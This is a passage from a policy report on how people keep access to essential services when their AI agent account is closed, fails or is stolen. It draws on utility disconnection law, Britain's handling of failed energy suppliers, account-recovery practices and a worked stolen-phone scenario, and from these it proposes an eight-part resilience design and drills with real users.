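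The industry postponed the closure of the copper network from the end of 2025 to January 2027, and Moore (2026), in *Openreach*, confirmed in November that this was still the deadline. In April, Openreach, which runs most of the lines, began telling providers about a pilot of emergency lines called Emergency Voice Access (Jackson's *Openreach Pilot Emergency UK Phone Lines for 2027 Analogue Switch-Off* (2026)). The Department of Health and Social Care's *Telecare and the digital switchover* (2026) gave housing providers guidance on protecting residents with alarms only in October, less than four months before the closure. The telecoms minister has since asked the heads of BT, Virgin Media and KCOM to assure him that they will complete the switchover safely (Telecompaper's *UK telecoms minister calls on operators to ensure safe PSTN shutdown* (2026)).

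Before an AI agent replaces an older route to a service, the provider would have to find out what else people get from that route. Landlines worked in power cuts, for example, although few people bought them for that reason. A bank clerk who sees the same pensioner every week may notice that a relative has started answering for her, even though this is not part of the clerk's job. A bank that closes the counter removes this protection without intending to.

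### What Memphis owed the Crafts

Willie and Mary Craft moved into a house in Memphis, Tennessee, in 1972. It had once been two homes and still had two gas meters and two electricity meters, so the city's utility sent them two sets of bills. They thought they were paying what they owed, but the utility cut them off five times for non-payment. Mary Craft missed work to visit its offices, where nobody gave her a satisfactory explanation or told her where else to take the dispute.

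In *Memphis Light, Gas and Water Division v. Craft* (1978), the US Supreme Court ruled six to three that the city owed the Crafts a fair procedure before cutting off their service. The Constitution forbids the government to take someone's property without due process, meaning fair procedure. The Court treated the Crafts' claim to continued service as property because Tennessee law let a utility end service only for good reason.

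The utility's final notice had told customers to pay by a certain date or lose service. The Court held that the notice also had to explain how to dispute a bill, and that before cutting off supply, the utility had to let customers meet an employee with the power to correct a mistake. The meeting could be informal, with no judge or lawyers.

Justice Powell, writing for the majority, weighed three things. The customer's interest was great, because losing heat or water even briefly can threaten health. The risk of error was real, partly because the utility relied on computers. The burden on the utility was small, since it already had staff who dealt with complaints and could still disconnect anyone whose objection failed. The right to sue was a poor substitute, because few people will hire a lawyer over a gas bill. The dissenters, led by Justice Stevens, thought customers already knew they could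 phone the utility about a bill, and that the Constitution did not require the utility to tell them. But Mary Craft had gone in person and still not reached anyone who could solve the problem.

The ruling does not bind an ordinary AI company. The Craft family's utility belonged to the city. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), the Court had held that a private electricity company was not the government, even though the state licensed and regulated it. American customers of private utilities therefore have to rely on state laws and regulators for similar rights. A city that offered its own AI agent for benefit applications might fall under *Craft* if it closed a resident's account, but the resident would first have to show that the law entitled her to the service.

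A statute could still copy the test. Before closing an account over a disputed payment, an AI provider would have to explain the reason, the deadline and how to reach someone with authority to reverse the decision. The OpenAI support staff who could not override a final decision would not satisfy it. Unpaid gas bills grow slowly, so a utility can wait a few days before disconnecting a customer, and an AI provider can do the same when a customer's card has expired. Suspected misuse is more like a leaking gas pipe, which a utility shuts off without notice, so the provider would have to hold the meeting immediately after the block.

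### Customers a utility may not cut off

Some rules limit disconnection even when the customer owes the money. In Britain, a supplier may not disconnect a pensioner between October and March if it knows she lives alone, or only with other pensioners or children. Massachusetts protects households in financial hardship from losing their heating between mid-November and mid-March. In New York, a doctor can postpone disconnection for 30 days by certifying a medical emergency, and can renew the certificate.

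These rules delay disconnection but do not cancel the debt, so customers can end winter owing more than they did at the start. Other customers may also pay some of that debt through higher prices. Regulators accept this because unpaid bills, unlike deaths from cold, can be remedied later.

Prepayment meters can defeat such protections. A household with one buys credit in advance, and when the credit runs out the supply stops without anyone at the company deciding to disconnect it. In February 2023 The Times reported that agents for British Gas had forced their way into vulnerable customers' homes to install the meters. Ofgem, the energy regulator, stopped forced installations and then allowed them again under stricter rules. Suppliers may no longer impose a prepayment meter on someone who needs a continuous supply for medical equipment. In other cases they must first try to contact the customer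 at least ten times and visit the home.

An AI subscription with a usage limit works like a prepayment meter. If a customer reaches the limit while the agent is halfway through her benefit claim, she can miss the deadline even though the provider has not closed her account or refused to serve her. A protective rule would let the agent finish an essential task it has started, or at least save the unfinished form and tell her where to submit it.

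Utilities learn who needs protection mainly from customers themselves, and many people never tell them. An AI provider could often guess from customers' chats that they were ill, but searching private conversations for signs of illness would seriously invade their privacy. The provider can instead let every customer finish essential tasks, such as ordering a prescription, so that it does not need to know who would be in danger if they could not.

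### How a British household changes supplier overnight

Britain separates the companies that sell energy from those that run the pipes and wires. When a seller fails, the gas and electricity keep flowing, and Ofgem only has to decide who will bill for them. The procedure, called "supplier of last resort", usually takes a few days.

1. Ofgem asks other suppliers whether they could take the failed company's customers and on what terms.
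2. It chooses one, cancels the failed company's licence and sets the time of the transfer, usually just after midnight.
3. From then on, the customers have a contract with the new supplier, although they have signed nothing.
4. The new supplier contacts them, takes a meter reading and normally honours any credit they had built up. They can leave without paying a fee.

Ofgem had to do this repeatedly when wholesale gas prices soared in 2021. Nearly 30 suppliers failed between that summer and the next spring, and many of them had sold cheap fixed-price contracts without buying the energy in advance. The procedure moved about 2.4 million households to new suppliers. The National Audit Office, which checks public spending, reported in June 2022 that the failures would cost £2.7 billion, or about £94 for every household. This was roughly £1,100 for each household that moved, mainly because the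 new suppliers had to buy energy for them at crisis prices. All customers paid through their bills, including those whose own suppliers had been careful.

The figure excludes Bulb, which had about 1.6 million customers and was too big for a rival to absorb at such prices. A court-appointed administrator kept it running with government money until Octopus Energy took it over in December 2022. An AI company with 100 million users would probably also need to be kept running this way, since no competitor keeps enough computing capacity idle to serve them.

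Every meter has a reference number, and databases outside the supplier's control record which company is responsible for it. Ofgem can use this short record to move a customer even if the failed supplier's staff have stopped working. Synapse's customers had no such protection because their intermediary held the only full ledger. Credit balances and contact details take longer to transfer because they come from the failed supplier's own files, so Ofgem tells people to photograph their meters and wait before switching again.

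An AI agent has no equivalent of the meter number. A successor would need a list of the owner's standing instructions, with the payee, amount, due date, reference number, limits and end date for each. Her bank or another company she chooses could keep an up-to-date copy. The list should not include passwords or signing keys.

Transferring a user to a new AI agent overnight without consent would also be wrong. One supplier's electricity is the same as another's, and a new supplier can do little with a meter number except send bills. But a new agent with the old one's permissions could spend the user's money and read her messages. The list can safely move overnight, with reminders of what is due, but payments should wait until she approves a new mandate. She may be unable to approve one if she is ill or has lost her phone, which is another reason to pay rent by standing order.

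### The argument for treating AI providers as utilities

The argument is that if people need a service, cannot easily replace it, and have much less power than its provider, the law should impose duties that competition and contracts would not produce.

*Abundant Intelligence*, a September 2025 blog post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supports the first premise by suggesting that people may eventually consider access to AI a fundamental human right. Altman was arguing for more data centres, not for legal duties on OpenAI. The premise is false for a person whose agent only finds restaurants, but it becomes true when an agent is her only practical way to claim a benefit or order medicine. This can happen because the other routes have closed or because she can no longer use them. The case for regulating the agent is therefore weaker if an office keeps its counter open.

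The law sometimes lags behind what people depend on. ACCAN, which represents phone users, points out in its *Inquiry into Triple Zero Service Outages* (2025) that mobile networks carry Australia's emergency calls but are not regulated as an essential service. In its *Triple Zero Legislative and Regulatory Review* (2026), ACCAN was still asking for minimum standards and a change in the law's aims. Australia has not settled the question for mobile phones, so it will probably take longer to settle it for AI agents.

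The second premise is the most doubtful. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok compete, and a user can open an account with most of them in minutes. Since October 2025 Claude has let users import a summary of what another chatbot remembers about them. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives cloud customers the right to switch providers and may cover some assistants. But an imported summary does not give the new assistant permission to use the user's bank account. A person whose provider closes her account without warning may not be able to export anything. Competing assistants can also fail at the same time, as they did on 3 September 2026.

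The relevant measure is how long a locked-out person takes to resume her essential tasks by any route. Nobody has published measurements of this. If she can pay the rent through her bank the same evening, rival assistants and fallbacks have achieved what a utility rule would. But if she needs a week to work out what was due and to whom, a choice of five assistants has not helped her in time.

Unequal power is easier to establish, because the provider writes the contract, decides whether a customer has broken it, and holds the evidence. Columbia law professor Tim Wu argues in *The Age of Extraction* (2025) that dominant technology platforms should face the kind of rules that once restrained railways and electricity companies. Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman made a similar case for AI in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Their main remedies, such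 as equal access to models and separation of business lines, protect companies that build on the technology, but would not by themselves get a locked-out person back into her account.

Opponents argue that utility rules protect the companies they are meant to restrain. Adam Thierer, a critic of technology regulation, warned in *The Perils of Classifying Social Media Platforms as Public Utilities* (2012) that regulators might turn temporary leaders into permanent monopolies. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose restricting powerful AI models to a few approved developers, because they think concentration makes society less resilient. They object to licensing, not to a duty to give notice, but an expensive duty could also concentrate the market. If compliance costs $10 million a year, a provider with 100 million users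 pays 10 cents per user, while one with 100,000 users pays $100 per user.

"Utility regulation" also combines duties that have different justifications. Price control makes sense mainly where customers have no alternative, but a right to notice can make sense even in a competitive market. British households could choose among dozens of energy suppliers in 2021 and still needed protection against disconnection and their supplier's bankruptcy.

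| Duty | What would justify it | Position of AI agents in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Price control | One provider and no practical substitute | Weak case, since several companies compete |
| Duty to accept every customer | No other route to an essential service | Weak where a counter or phone line remains |
| Handover of emergency requests | Harm within minutes | Strong for any agent on a phone |
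| Notice and a person who can correct mistakes | Harm before the customer can find a replacement | Strong for agents that pay bills or file claims |
| Plan for the provider's failure | Customers cannot rebuild their instructions quickly | Strong where only the provider stores them |

The last three duties cost much less than price control and leave companies free to compete. A regulator could limit them to agents that make payments or file official forms, which would exempt most small chatbots. Exempting every small company would be riskier. Britain made it easy to become an energy supplier, and as a result many suppliers could not survive a rise in prices. Ofgem has since set suppliers a target of £115 in capital for each household that buys both gas and electricity from them. A smaller reserve might be enough for an AI provider if it covered a month in which customers could log in, download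 their instructions and move them elsewhere.

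## What the cases have in common, and a design drawn from them

Customers of British energy suppliers that went bankrupt kept their gas and electricity, but Synapse's customers lost access to savings that banks were still holding when it went bankrupt. The table compares the nine cases. For agents' payments and the European wallet, it describes what the rules would do, because neither has yet produced a well-documented lockout.

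| Case | What failed | Was the fallback independent? | Did money or food keep flowing? | Who had to prove what? | Who bore the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closures at Apple and OpenAI | The provider shut out rightful users | No, most of Apple's help channels needed the closed account | Yes at the bank, no for credit held by the provider | Owners, that they had broken no rule | Owners, though OpenAI restored some credits |
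| Meta's account recovery | A tool sent reset links to strangers | No, owners could not reach a person | Rarely at stake | The requester, only that they could open a mailbox | Account owners |
| Agents' payments | The owner loses the login and the agent keeps its permission | Yes, if the bank can identify her by phone | Yes, unless the agent's provider closes her account | The owner, that she withdrew permission | Unsettled in the United States |
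| AI outages | Servers and network routes | Doubtful, Claude and Grok may have shared a data centre | Mostly, though the power failure at De Novo's data centre stopped Apple Pay and Google Pay in Ukraine | Nobody | Users, in lost hours |
| British benefits websites | DWP closed them after an attack | Partly, the counters lost their systems for a day | Yes, for regular payments | Claimants, when they first tried to claim | Mainly people whose benefits cannot be backdated |
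| Indian rations | Fingerprint checks and the records behind them | No, dealers lost grain by using it | No, for many families | Customers, their identity at each visit | Poor households |
| European wallet | A thief takes the phone that holds the identity | Only if the owner has a physical card | Depends on each service | The owner, her identity all over again | The owner, in time and lost records |
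| Synapse | The only full ledger of who owned what | No | Mostly no, for 219 million dollars | Banks, which customer owned which dollar | Customers |
| Optus and the utilities | Emergency calls at Optus, suppliers' finances in Britain | No at Optus, yes for British energy | Yes, for British energy | In Memphis, the Crafts, that their bills were wrong | Callers at Optus, all customers in Britain |

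### What recurs

Money, food and energy kept reaching users where each delivery needed no new proof from them. DWP pays an approved claim without a login, and a British gas pipe works whichever company sends the bill. In India, by contrast, each sack of rice depended on a fresh fingerprint match, and at Synapse each payment depended on a ledger that the banks did not trust. This is the most consistent pattern in the table, but the nine cases are not a random sample. They were chosen because they are well documented, and lockouts that ended quietly leave fewer records.

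Most of the organisations had a formal fallback, but it often failed because the person running it lacked the power or a reason to help. OpenAI's support staff could not reopen a final decision. Ration dealers could override the machine but paid for the grain themselves if they did. Optus's call-centre staff followed a script that gave them no reason to escalate reports of failed emergency calls.

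Users also had to prove things that the organisation already knew. Apple could see that somebody had redeemed the gift card, and DWP knew on which days its websites were closed. The organisations rarely published how many people they had shut out. OpenAI gave no total for wrongful suspensions, nor DWP for missed payments, and India's food ministry held no data on cards that states had cancelled because of electronic identity checks.

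### Where the cases differ

Lockouts last longer when somebody has to settle a question about the user. Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all recovered within four hours on 3 September, because engineers can repair a server without knowing who any customer is. Universal Credit's website took six days to recover, and even then DWP warned that access might be intermittent, as Peters reported. When a provider closes an account, someone has to settle what the user did. Buttfield-Addison got his Apple account back five days after publicising his case, and the researcher @log4j waited 11 days for OpenAI. Some Synapse customers were still waiting after 19 months, because nobody could establish whose money was missing.

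In account recovery, the provider doubts who the user is, so leniency can harm the rightful owner. Accepting weak proof of identity helps owners get back in quickly, but it also helped the impostors who used Meta's tool. Quickly reinstating a wrongly closed account carries little risk if the login was never in doubt. IDPro similarly concludes, after comparing several companies' recovery procedures, that each may be correct for the threats that company faces. One rule for every lockout would therefore be too strict for outages and mistaken closures, or too lenient for thefts.

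### A design in eight parts

The combination below is an inference from the nine cases. Several of its parts already exist in a standard, a product or an industry agreement, which is named alongside the part.

The core of the design is a short list of payments and deliveries that continue without a login, such as rent, regular medicine and incoming benefits. This follows the example of DWP's payments and avoids the problem seen with Indian rations. Sweden's offline card scheme comes close to this for purchases in shops. Since 1 July 2026 it has covered disruptions of up to seven days for most adults with cards from the seven issuers that signed the agreement, according to the Riksbank's *Offline payments*.

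Outside that core, the provider can suspend each function separately. Buttfield-Addison lost his messages and photos over a gift card because a block on one function spread to others. Apple already separates functions when a phone is away from familiar places. *About Stolen Device Protection for iPhone* explains that a thief who knows the passcode cannot open saved passwords without the owner's face or fingerprint. Changing the Apple Account password requires a face or fingerprint scan, an hour's wait and a second scan. The passcode alone still works for purchases with Apple Pay. Applying this separation to account closures is this report's inference.

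The owner marks each standing instruction in advance to continue, continue up to a limit, or stop, since nobody can ask her during a lockout. The bank enforces these choices. No payment scheme described so far includes this, and under Google's AP2 an unexpired mandate stays valid whether or not the owner can log in.

The fallback must share neither a login nor a supplier with the agent. A second account with the same company is a poor choice because two accounts on one phone can trigger the same restriction. 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), an article from a Chinese AI news outlet, reports that around 2 November OpenAI began limiting how many paid accounts could use one device or payment card. A bank is a better choice but may not be fully separate. Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026) reports a survey by the Bank of England and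 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) that found AI from outside suppliers in 53 per cent of high-materiality systems, those whose failure would matter most. If a bank's own assistant and the customer's agent use the same model, one outage can stop both, and the customer then needs the bank's old menu or a clerk.

In this design, a user who recovers an account regains access in stages. Google does part of this already. If someone cannot pass an extra check before a sensitive action, such as adding a forwarding address in Gmail, Google may block the action for seven days (Google's *Verify it’s you when you complete a sensitive action*). After someone changes the recovery details, Google may also keep sending codes to the old ones for seven days, so the owner can still get back in if a thief made the change (Google's *Set up recovery options*).

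Delaying the whole account is less precise than delaying specific functions. Google can delay a recovery request from a few hours to several days, and longer for people who have added two-step verification (*Why your account recovery request is delayed*). An older Google page, *Learn why your account recovery request is delayed*, gives a range of 6 hours to 30 days. A month's delay is unpleasant for email but could be fatal for medicine, so the design delays only the functions that a thief wants.

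A named person must have the power to override an automatic decision. The user must be told who is handling the case and be able to ask for that person again. This requirement draws on the Crafts' five disconnections in Memphis and the forum posts about OpenAI's final decisions. The US Supreme Court required something similar of city utilities in 1978. NIST lets a provider recover accounts through a member of staff if the provider has analysed the risk and documented the method.

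The user also keeps a portable record, outside the agent, of prescriptions, open applications and payments due. Meter numbers allowed Britain to move 2.4 million households, whereas people could not be paid because Synapse held the only ledger. After the November closures at OpenAI, some users said they could no longer reach saved chats and memories, according to unverified reports in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026). Anyone who had relied on an agent to remember their insurer and rent date would have lost that information.

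Finally, the provider publishes how many rightful users it locked out, why, and how long each group waited to resume essential tasks. Nobody in the nine cases did this in full. British banks come nearest, because the FCA requires them to document an assessment of their own resilience every year, but FCA's *Operational resilience* (2026) describes this document as information for a firm's board, not its customers. An average would hide the longest waits, so the provider publishes the wait that 95 per cent of users did not exceed and the number of users still waiting.

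### A phone stolen on Friday evening

Suppose a woman's agent holds her digital identity document, her repeat prescription and permission to pay from her bank account. The account contains 2,400 euros, and her rent of 900 euros is due on Monday. She has one epilepsy tablet left, for Saturday morning. The amounts and times in this example are invented.

At 19.10 on Friday a thief who has watched her type her passcode takes her phone in a bar. MacRumors' *Enable Stolen Device Protection* describes thieves who used this method to empty bank accounts. At 19.20 the thief tells the agent to send 1,500 euros to a new payee. At 19.35 the thief asks the provider to reset the account password, to keep access after she blocks the phone. She gets to a friend's phone at 20.30.

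**If the provider fails secure**, it closes the whole account after the strange transfer at 19.20, and the thief gets nothing. But the provider sends recovery codes to the stolen phone, and its counter is shut until 10.00 on Monday, so she has no access for almost 63 hours. The rent goes unpaid. The pharmacy receives her prescriptions only through the agent, so she spends Saturday looking for an out-of-hours doctor.

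This can still be the right choice for a provider that can only close the whole account or leave it open. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the user is an impostor, who could take the 2,400 euros and borrow another 3,600 in her name. The expected loss from leaving the account open is then 3,600 euros. Closing it is better unless the harm to a rightful user would exceed 9,000 euros, since a 40 per cent chance of that harm is also an expected loss of 3,600.

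**If the provider is lenient**, the transfer goes through. At 19.35 the provider texts a reset code to the phone in the thief's hand. The thief sets a new password, replaces her email address, copies her identity document and by 20.00 has transferred the other 900 euros. When she calls for help, the provider offers to send a code to the address on file, which is now the thief's. The owners who complained to American attorneys general about stolen Meta accounts were in the same position. She may need weeks to recover the account, and her rent payment fails in the meantime.

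**Under the proposed design**, the weekend goes as follows.

| Time | What happens | Part of the design |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 19.20 | The bank holds the transfer for 24 hours because the payee is new, and emails her. The thief can still tap the phone for up to 50 euros a day and spends 45. | Sorted instructions |
| Friday 19.35 | The provider requires two proofs obtained by different methods, and the thief has one. It leaves the password alone and warns every address on file and her trusted contact. | Staged restoration |
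| Friday 20.30 | On her friend's phone she opens the provider's loss page and enters her password. The provider suspends the stolen phone and cancels the reset request. The rent and the prescription stay active. | Separate suspension |
| Friday 20.45 | She rings the bank, which switches off the card in the phone and leaves the plastic one working. | Independent fallback |
| Saturday 09.30 | The pharmacist finds her prescription in the pharmacy's own copy, checks her identity card and hands over the tablets. She pays 15 euros by card and PIN. | Core without login |
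| Saturday 12.00 | On a new phone she enters a code she had kept on paper at home and another that her friend receives as her trusted contact. She can read her records and pay existing payees, but not add new ones. | Staged restoration |
| Monday 06.00 | The bank pays the rent. | Core without login |
| Monday 10.00 | A named member of staff checks her identity card, lifts the remaining limits and has her digital identity document reissued. | Human override |

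She ends with 1,440 euros, after losing 45 to the thief and paying for the tablets and the rent.

| Design | Taken by the thief, before any refund | Tablets | Rent | Everyday functions back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail secure | Nothing | If she finds a doctor | Late | Monday 10.00 |
| Lenient | 2,400 euros and a copy of her identity document | Available, but she has no money in the account | Bounces | After weeks |
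| Proposed | 45 euros | Saturday 09.30 | On time | Saturday 12.00 |

Two steps come from existing practice. NIST's guidelines let a user report a lost credential with only one proof, but require more to recover an account that can use two factors. A false report does limited damage, because a provider that suspends a credential should reactivate it once the owner logs in with another credential and asks. Google's recovery contacts work much like the friend on Saturday. *Add, manage & use recovery contacts* explains that the contact sees three numbers and must pick the one the owner has given them. A friend who hears her voice on the phone is harder to fool than one who gets a text message.

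The result depends on what the thief left behind. If her purse had gone too, she would have had no plastic card or identity card, so the friend would have had to lend her money and the pharmacist would have had to ring her doctor. If she had forgotten the password, she would have needed to reach a person by phone at 20.30 on a Friday. If the thief had been her partner, the partner might have been the trusted contact, and Apple's extra checks do not apply by default in familiar places such as home. Someone whose partner takes the phone needs the named member of staff from the start.

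### Who should provide each part

No single company can supply all eight parts, because the agent's provider cannot dispense tablets and a pharmacy cannot reopen an account. The division of duties in the table is an inference, and the last column gives the closest existing rule.

| Party | Duties | Closest existing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agent provider | Suspend functions separately, keep login, export and appeal open, employ people who can override, copy the owner's instructions to the bank, publish the count | The EU's duty to give reasons, where it applies |
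| Payment firm | Enforce the sorted instructions, accept loss reports by phone, keep a physical card working, know each customer's balance without asking anyone else | Britain's limits on disruption and Sweden's offline cards |
| Service, such as a pharmacy or benefits office | Keep a recent copy of its records, serve people at a counter or by phone, treat a claim blocked by its own outage as made on time | The EU's ban on disadvantaging people without a wallet |
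| State | Decide which functions are essential, collect lists of shared suppliers in confidence, check the counts, provide identity papers and counters for people who have no device | Britain's oversight of critical suppliers |

Whoever fails in one of these duties should bear the resulting loss. If the bank pays a new payee after she has reported the theft, the bank should refund her. If the provider resets her password for a stranger, the provider should pay. At Meta, the account owners bore the loss from a faulty check that only Meta could have fixed. A company that does not pay for such mistakes has less reason to prevent them.

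Britain has begun to oversee suppliers to financial firms directly. Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, reports that three financial regulators now jointly supervise nine companies. The first four, designated in July, were the cloud businesses of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list. The supervision covers only services whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once, and those firms remain responsible for their own suppliers.

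### Cost, new attacks and fallbacks that decay

Every part of the design costs money, and even well-funded firms find resilience hard. The FCA wrote in March 2026 that many firms would struggle to stay within their own limits after a severe cyberattack or a major failure at a supplier. Regulators also have not settled who pays for oversight. Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) reports that they are taking comments until 19 January 2027.

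Providing a named member of staff probably costs less than it sounds. As an invented example, suppose a provider has 10 million users, and one in 200 needs a person's help each year. At 45 minutes a case and 40 euros an hour, that is 1.5 million euros a year, or 15 cents per user. The main difficulty is fixed costs, such as a separate loss page, a second login system and regular tests, which are hardest for small providers to cover. Those providers could share the facilities, but then one failure could affect all of them. A regulator would need real figures before deciding which providers to exempt.

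A more serious objection is that each fallback gives attackers another way in. After the DWP attack, Louis Mosley of the software company Palantir said that AI models find weaknesses faster than defenders can catch them (AIAIAI.FYI's *DWP restores universal credit online platform six days after AI-enabled cyber-attack* (2026)). Banks also have trouble telling who is using their existing channels. In October, Hale reported that AI agents the banks had not approved posed a threat to online banking security (*US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts* (2026)).

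The best defence is to give each fallback very little power. The pharmacy counter can release one month's tablets but cannot change a password, and the loss page can suspend a phone but cannot add one. The portable record contains no login details, but it does reveal where its owner lives and what medicine she takes, so she should store it as carefully as a bank statement. Staff with the power to override remain the weak point, because callers can deceive or bribe them. Clorox, for example, alleged that a caller had deceived its contractor's help desk. One employee should therefore be able to restore everyday functions alone, but changing contact details after a disputed recovery should require a second employee and a notice to the old address.

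Fallbacks also become less reliable when nobody uses them. People forget PINs, cards expire, trusted contacts change their numbers and clerks lose the habit of filling in paper forms. The Riksbank's governor urged people to keep cards and cash and to "use these payment methods regularly", according to Finextra's *Sweden's Riksbank works on offline payments in contingency planning for war outbreak*. The bank's advice for 2026 adds that people who pay by phone should have their physical cards available in case the phone runs out of power or stops working (Riksbank, 2026). NIST recommends reminding users every year to review their recovery contacts. Because reminders are easy to ignore, an agent could do better by asking its owner to pay for one shopping trip every few months with the plastic card.

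### Drills with real users

A drill shows whether a fallback works for the people who need it. The FCA reports that some banks already test jointly with their suppliers, but these tests do not show whether a 78-year-old customer can find the phone number. The procedure proposed here extends the tests to customers.

Twice a year, the provider would recruit volunteers, give them some cash in case the drill goes wrong, and switch off their agent and login for a day. Each volunteer would try to pay a bill, obtain a prescription, prove their identity to an office, report a stolen phone and reach a person with the power to override the system. Observers would record how long each task took and at what point anyone gave up. The bank and the pharmacy would take part without knowing the date, because staff who expect a drill will look up the procedure beforehand.

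When a provider recruits volunteers to test its fallback, who they are matters more than how many there are. Suppose the fallback fails for 2 per cent of all users. With 150 volunteers chosen at random, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one will encounter the fault. But if all the failures fall on one group that makes up 8 per cent of users, a quarter of that group is locked out, and ten volunteers from the group have a 94 per cent chance of exposing the fault. O'Connor (2026) argues in *The customer authentication gap banks can't afford to ignore* that banks' stronger login checks have made access harder for many disabled customers. A provider should therefore recruit separately among blind people, people with worn fingerprints, people who share a phone and people who have no smartphone.

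Other testers, with the volunteers' consent, would impersonate them by ringing the loss line, approaching trusted contacts and asking staff for an override, knowing only what a pickpocket or a former partner would know. Both drills must test the same version of the system. A provider that loosens its checks after a bad result with volunteers, but doesn't test against impostors until the following year, could have the same fault as Meta for months.

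The provider would publish both results, including how many volunteers failed each task and how many impostors got through. Before the drill, it would set a pass mark, such as 95 per cent of each group being able to pay a bill and obtain medicine within 24 hours. If a group misses the mark, the provider should keep the older route to the service open for that group until the group passes a later drill.
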